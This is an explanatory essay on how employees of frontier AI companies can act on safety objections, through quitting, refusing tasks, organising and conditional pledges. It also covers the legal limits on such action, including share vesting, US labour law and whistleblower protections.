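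Events in 2026 suggest that the damage wasn't permanent. Olson counted around 200 safety staff at OpenAI, far more than Kokotajlo's 16, though she probably defined safety more broadly. OpenAI's employees also became more willing to challenge their executives, with new people replacing the many earlier critics who had left. But a large safety team may have little influence, and a company can lose a safety team without anyone resigning. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, which existed to keep the company true to its founding purpose. The team's leader said the work was "wrapping up" and took the title "chief futurist".

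Coxon's departure did not directly weaken Anthropic's safety teams, because he had worked on training models. It may even have strengthened them, because Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and could now say publicly, to an enormous audience, what they had presumably been saying at work.

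## Is it better to quit, to refuse particular tasks, or to organise?

Coxon resigned, while Hubinger and Marks backed him publicly and kept their jobs. An employee who objects to what her company is doing can also leave without saying why, refuse particular tasks, or organise with colleagues.

| Tactic | How it is meant to work | Main cost to the employee | Can outsiders check it? | How the company can blunt it |
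| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet exit | The company loses her work | Unvested shares and influence inside | They can see that she left, but not why | Hire someone else |
| Public resignation | Her warning reaches the public and politicians | The same, plus some future employers | Yes, easily | Wait for the attention to fade |
| Task refusal | The company has to give way or dismiss her | Stress, a stalled career, perhaps her job | Rarely, unless the company dismisses her | Give her other work |
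| Organising | The company can't afford to lose so many people | Time, and the risk of retaliation | Yes, if someone independent counts the members | Offer a small concession or dismiss the organisers |

It usually makes sense to try refusing tasks or organising before quitting, because both require a job and employees who try them can still resign later. Quitting also gives up the ability to threaten resignation. The main exceptions are people who think they do serious harm every week they stay, and people who have an unusually good chance of being heard if they leave now.

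### Leaving quietly or in public

Quitting quietly makes most sense for a researcher who is hard to replace and has better work to go to. Many founders of AI safety nonprofits used to work at frontier companies, and their background helped them raise money. But managers learn very little from a quiet exit, since they can attribute it to pay or exhaustion.

A public resignation is easy to understand and to check. Coxon's post had 159 million views when Newton wrote about it in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), and nobody needed inside knowledge to see that he had given up his job. Someone who resigns can also choose the day and brief journalists beforehand, unlike someone waiting to be dismissed.

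The drawback of quitting is that an employee can do it only once. Once she has left, the company gains little by negotiating with her. Her resignation is more likely to change its policy if colleagues who stay take up the same complaint.

### Refusing tasks until the company dismisses you

Around the time Coxon left, an online debate began over whether people like him should stay and refuse to do harmful work. The writer who started it advised employees to turn down bad tasks and see whether the company fired them. If the company as a whole was doing harm, the writer advised them to refuse all work until it changed, for example by stopping its training runs.

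He thought a dismissal would make bigger headlines than a resignation. Executives at these companies want staff to see them as thoughtful and sincere, which would be harder if they fired a respected colleague for following her conscience. They would probably negotiate first, and other employees would learn that they could refuse too. Meanwhile, nobody with fewer scruples would take her place. He also thought refusal was a more convincing signal than resignation, because other companies would hesitate to hire someone who might stop working on moral grounds.

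Several people replied that the company probably wouldn't fire her for refusing. It could give her a harmless job with no influence, wait until she made an unrelated mistake, and dismiss her for that. Outsiders would then struggle to work out what had happened, as they have with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Another critic pointed out that everyone understands what leaving a company means. Staying on the payroll while refusing some work and arguing with managers is harder to verify, and the employee can more easily fool herself about how much she is refusing.

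Money also makes an employee's protest less convincing. Suppose a researcher is due $4 million of shares in equal monthly parts over four years. She receives about $83,000 of shares for each month the company keeps her on. She may be sincere, but a sceptic will notice that she is making a lot of money from the company while she protests.

Refusing particular tasks can still work sometimes. One researcher said he joined OpenAI committed to doing nothing harmful, including capabilities research, and that the company let him keep to that. But he joined when OpenAI's culture was different, and he had a relaxed manager and an established reputation in machine learning. A new engineer on a team that trains models would have much less room to refuse.

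It also matters whether there is a clear task to refuse. An engineer can refuse to build a targeting system for drones, and a journalist can explain that refusal in one sentence. A safety researcher who objects to her company's general direction may have nothing to refuse except useful safety work. If she stops doing that work, the company can dismiss her and truthfully say that she wasn't doing her job.

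There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier company firing a researcher for openly refusing capabilities work, so both sides are guessing about how the public would react. The critics are probably right that the company would just move her to another team, since it can easily do that with one person. Refusal is therefore more useful for letting someone keep working without doing what she thinks is wrong than for provoking a scandal. Twenty people refusing the same task would put more pressure on the company, because it would struggle to find harmless jobs for all of them without delaying the project.

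### Organising

In November 2026, Scott Alexander, who doesn't want careful people to quit, argued for organising. His argument depends on AI researchers being scarce enough that companies can't easily do without them. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to bring such people together. A coalition doesn't need a ballot or the employer's recognition, so it can start more quickly than a union and include people from rival companies, but employers have no duty to bargain with it.

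Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had tried to organise his colleagues earlier that year. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his campaign, which began in January after Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. He wanted Google to stop selling services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, he also tried to stop Google from agreeing.

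Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace might be enough. He then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist, helps lead its work on Gemini and had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a bad deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. Several senior employees also indicated that they would support Dean if he took a stand.

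Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It would require human control over the use of force and ban using AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-member body would advise on military contracts, and a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any cases where executives overruled it. Demis Hassabis asked two senior policy people to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never heard what they thought.

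In April, Google signed a contract saying that the Pentagon "should not" use its AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Dean had publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and he stayed at Google. Turner, who resigned, doesn't think Dean threatened to leave, though outsiders can't know what Dean said in private.

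The campaign may have had some effect. *The New York Times* reported in March that the legal brief had made some Pentagon officials more worried that Google might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018. But the 250 people who signed did not threaten to leave, and the plan depended on one man who had never agreed to do so. Turner was probably right that a few stars matter more than a crowd. However, stars usually have the most to lose and the best access to executives, so they have good reasons to prefer to raise concerns privately.

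A formal process did better in one case. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Staff therefore have a reason to campaign for reviews with real authority, as well as against particular contracts.

#### Would organised staff want more safety?

Employees may not use their power the way safety advocates hope. One reply to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* says it isn't obvious that workers care as much about safety as managers do. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* adds that if a pause would anger many employees, the company has a strong incentive never to pause. Its staff might break the pause or take their skills to a rival. By forcing Altman's return, OpenAI's employees showed that they can unite to protect their company's growth.

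A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* raises two further problems. Workers often organise over dangers to themselves, but much less often over harms such as air pollution that don't directly affect their work. And if safety-minded people get a reputation for slowing companies down, recruiters may start to screen them out. A company would lose a lot by screening out a particular top researcher it needs, but little when hundreds of good graduates apply for the same job.

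JS Tan, a technology worker and organiser, told Blanc in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026) that technology companies have also become more hostile to their workers since about 2022. When interest rates rose, they became less willing to spend freely on staff. Tan says they also deliberately cut groups such as AI ethics teams to regain power over employees. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI in particular has eroded workers' bargaining power. This loss of bargaining power is a serious problem for Alexander's argument if it affects most staff at frontier companies, but less so if the leading researchers remain scarce.

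Even strong staff organisations may have limited aims. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely argues that AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to stop companies from trying to build AI that can replace people. He urges them to use that influence before AI can do their research.

Lovely describes a tactic that supporters of the DeepMind union have considered, a "research strike". Staff would stop work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, but continue minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice. This could slow research, but a hidden strike isn't open refusal, and managers can't respond to it. An announced strike would be more honest and would probably put more pressure on the company.

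### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

Many people might be willing to stop work if they knew that others would too. A conditional pledge tries to solve this problem by asking nobody to act until enough people have signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests this version:

1. Each signer promises to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company sign.
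2. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers keep the names secret.
3. A website shows how many people have signed at each company, without naming the companies.
4. If every company reaches N, the organisers publish the names and the signers stop.

Signers of the pledge could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The pledge applies to individuals, unlike Irving's idea of a pause by a whole company.

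How many researchers quit depends heavily on how many others each one needs to see leave first. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, the first will leave regardless of what the others do, the second will leave once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who will leave only once the other 99 have. They will then leave one by one until all 100 have gone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same pattern in 1978 to explain how riots spread.

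Now suppose the second researcher becomes slightly more cautious and will leave only after two others have, instead of one. The first researcher leaves, but nobody else is willing to follow just one person, so the departures stop there, even though the other 98 feel the same as before.

A pledge can fix this. If all 100 people secretly tell an organiser how many others would have to leave before they would, the organiser can see that everyone would be satisfied if they all left together. But the pledge also fails if the second researcher refuses to sign. Only 99 people remain, so the person who needs 99 others has only 98 and drops out. The person who needs 98 then has only 97 and drops out too, and this continues until only the first researcher is left.

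| What changes | How many leave one at a time | How many leave under a pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The second researcher needs two others instead of one | 1 | 100 |
| The second researcher won't leave at all | 1 | 1 |
| She won't leave, but everyone else needs five fewer others | 99 | 99 |

The last row shows why it helps to reduce everyone's risk. If a fund promised to cover signers' salaries, people might be willing to sign with fewer others, and the group could then go ahead even if one member dropped out. Real groups don't have such evenly spaced thresholds, but organisers would still be wise to recruit more people than they need.

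The proposed pledge makes this harder by requiring N signers at every company. Its list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N is 50, and six of them have 200 signers each but the seventh has only 49, nobody stops work, even though 1,200 people at the other six are ready to. Chinese researchers may face consequences worse than losing their jobs, and xAI has almost no safety staff to start a campaign. A pledge limited to three or four companies would be much easier to trigger, but the others would keep working.

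Secrecy is another difficulty. According to the proposal itself, there may be no completely safe way to confirm someone's work email address without the employer finding out. People are cautious even about much milder requests. The July 2026 letter asked only for help in building tools to slow AI development, and its signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

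An unsuccessful pledge might still be useful. The proposal suggests that if few researchers sign, governments will have more reason to regulate, because it will be clear that the industry won't restrain itself. But companies could just as easily cite the low number as evidence that their staff aren't worried. Many signatures would be harder to dismiss, even if the pledge never took effect.

In another version, employees would promise to resign together if their company crossed a red line, such as abandoning a specific safety commitment. An independent person would count the signers and decide whether the company had crossed it. The line would be hard to choose because few people will give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, but a breach serious enough to unite them may come too late. The company would also have a strong incentive to stop just short of the line.

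### What it costs to leave

For many employees, the biggest cost of quitting is losing unvested shares, which the company has promised them but will hand over only if they stay. If the researcher with $4 million of shares leaves after one year, she keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million. If 100 people in her position left together, they would give up $300 million. A support fund could pay each of them $150,000 for a total of $15 million, but it could hardly replace their shares.

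This is a strong argument for temporary stoppages. If she stopped work for three months and the company kept her on, she would lose at most $250,000 of shares, a twelfth of what she would lose by quitting. If the company dismissed her, she would lose the rest too. Staff who form a union could try to negotiate for their shares to keep vesting during a strike.

Immigrants face an additional risk because someone on an H-1B visa, a common US permit for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the yearly limit on these visas, so they could hire some people who leave in protest. But they would have to offer real work, and few could suddenly take on dozens of researchers.

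Contracts can also limit what people say after they leave. In 2024, *Habryka's Shortform Feed* reported that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to promise never to criticise it, and never to reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such promises to shares that employees had already earned, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and was now removing them. He said that Anthropic wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed could say so. One former employee confirmed that his agreement had explicitly required secrecy, and said Anthropic had since released him from it. Another, who left in 2023, said the company had never offered him such an agreement.

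That year, former OpenAI employees also published a letter about the risks of AI and the agreements that kept staff quiet. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised them for concentrating on paperwork instead of warning people about the dangers. But people can't give detailed warnings if their contracts forbid it, so it was reasonable to tackle the contracts first. Former employees who are free to criticise a company are still bound by ordinary confidentiality rules, so they may be able to say that it is reckless but not publish the test results that convinced them.

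### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. If several AI researchers protest together about their hours, pay or treatment, their employer generally can't fire them for it.

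A protest about public safety alone usually isn't protected. The law covers people's interests as employees, which the courts have repeatedly distinguished from concern for others. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that it didn't protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline because the heat was endangering residents. The board found that they had made the call for the residents and not for themselves or their colleagues. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute.

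If employees of AI developers argued that extinction would kill them too, a court would probably say that the danger had too little to do with their jobs, because it would kill everyone else as well. They would have a stronger case if they asked for something that affects them as workers, such as protection from retaliation when they report a dangerous model, or a right to refuse military projects. A letter that asked for both such a right and a pause would be harder to decide on, and the outcome might depend on who sat on the Board.

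Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. US law generally doesn't protect employees who refuse part of their work while accepting full pay. So even a group that refuses tasks together has less protection than one that walks out completely, and a research strike in California would be risky. DeepMind's London staff are under British law. A full strike also carries risk, because a US employer can permanently replace people who strike for better terms, though it has to offer them suitable vacancies later.

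The act excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. Whether a research lead counts as one depends on what she actually decides. The act therefore gives the least protection to some of the people with the most bargaining power. A company must negotiate with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which models it builds. A union could still make dissent safer by winning a rule that the company can dismiss people only for good cause.

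### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law also protects these employees if they report that a company has broken SB 53, for instance by making false statements about catastrophic risk. The largest companies must give staff a way to report anonymously.

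These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. They wouldn't have covered Coxon's post, because he trained models, addressed the public and didn't accuse Anthropic of a specific breach. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would also cover contractors, but it too would protect reports to officials and managers, not posts on X.

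Older laws help in some cases. California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their managers, and those who refuse to take part in something illegal. This covers an engineer who refuses to falsify a safety report, but not one who refuses to train a more powerful model, because training one is legal. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, federal law has also protected its employees if they report that it is defrauding shareholders. A researcher might be able to use that law if the company told investors it had completed a safety test that it had skipped.
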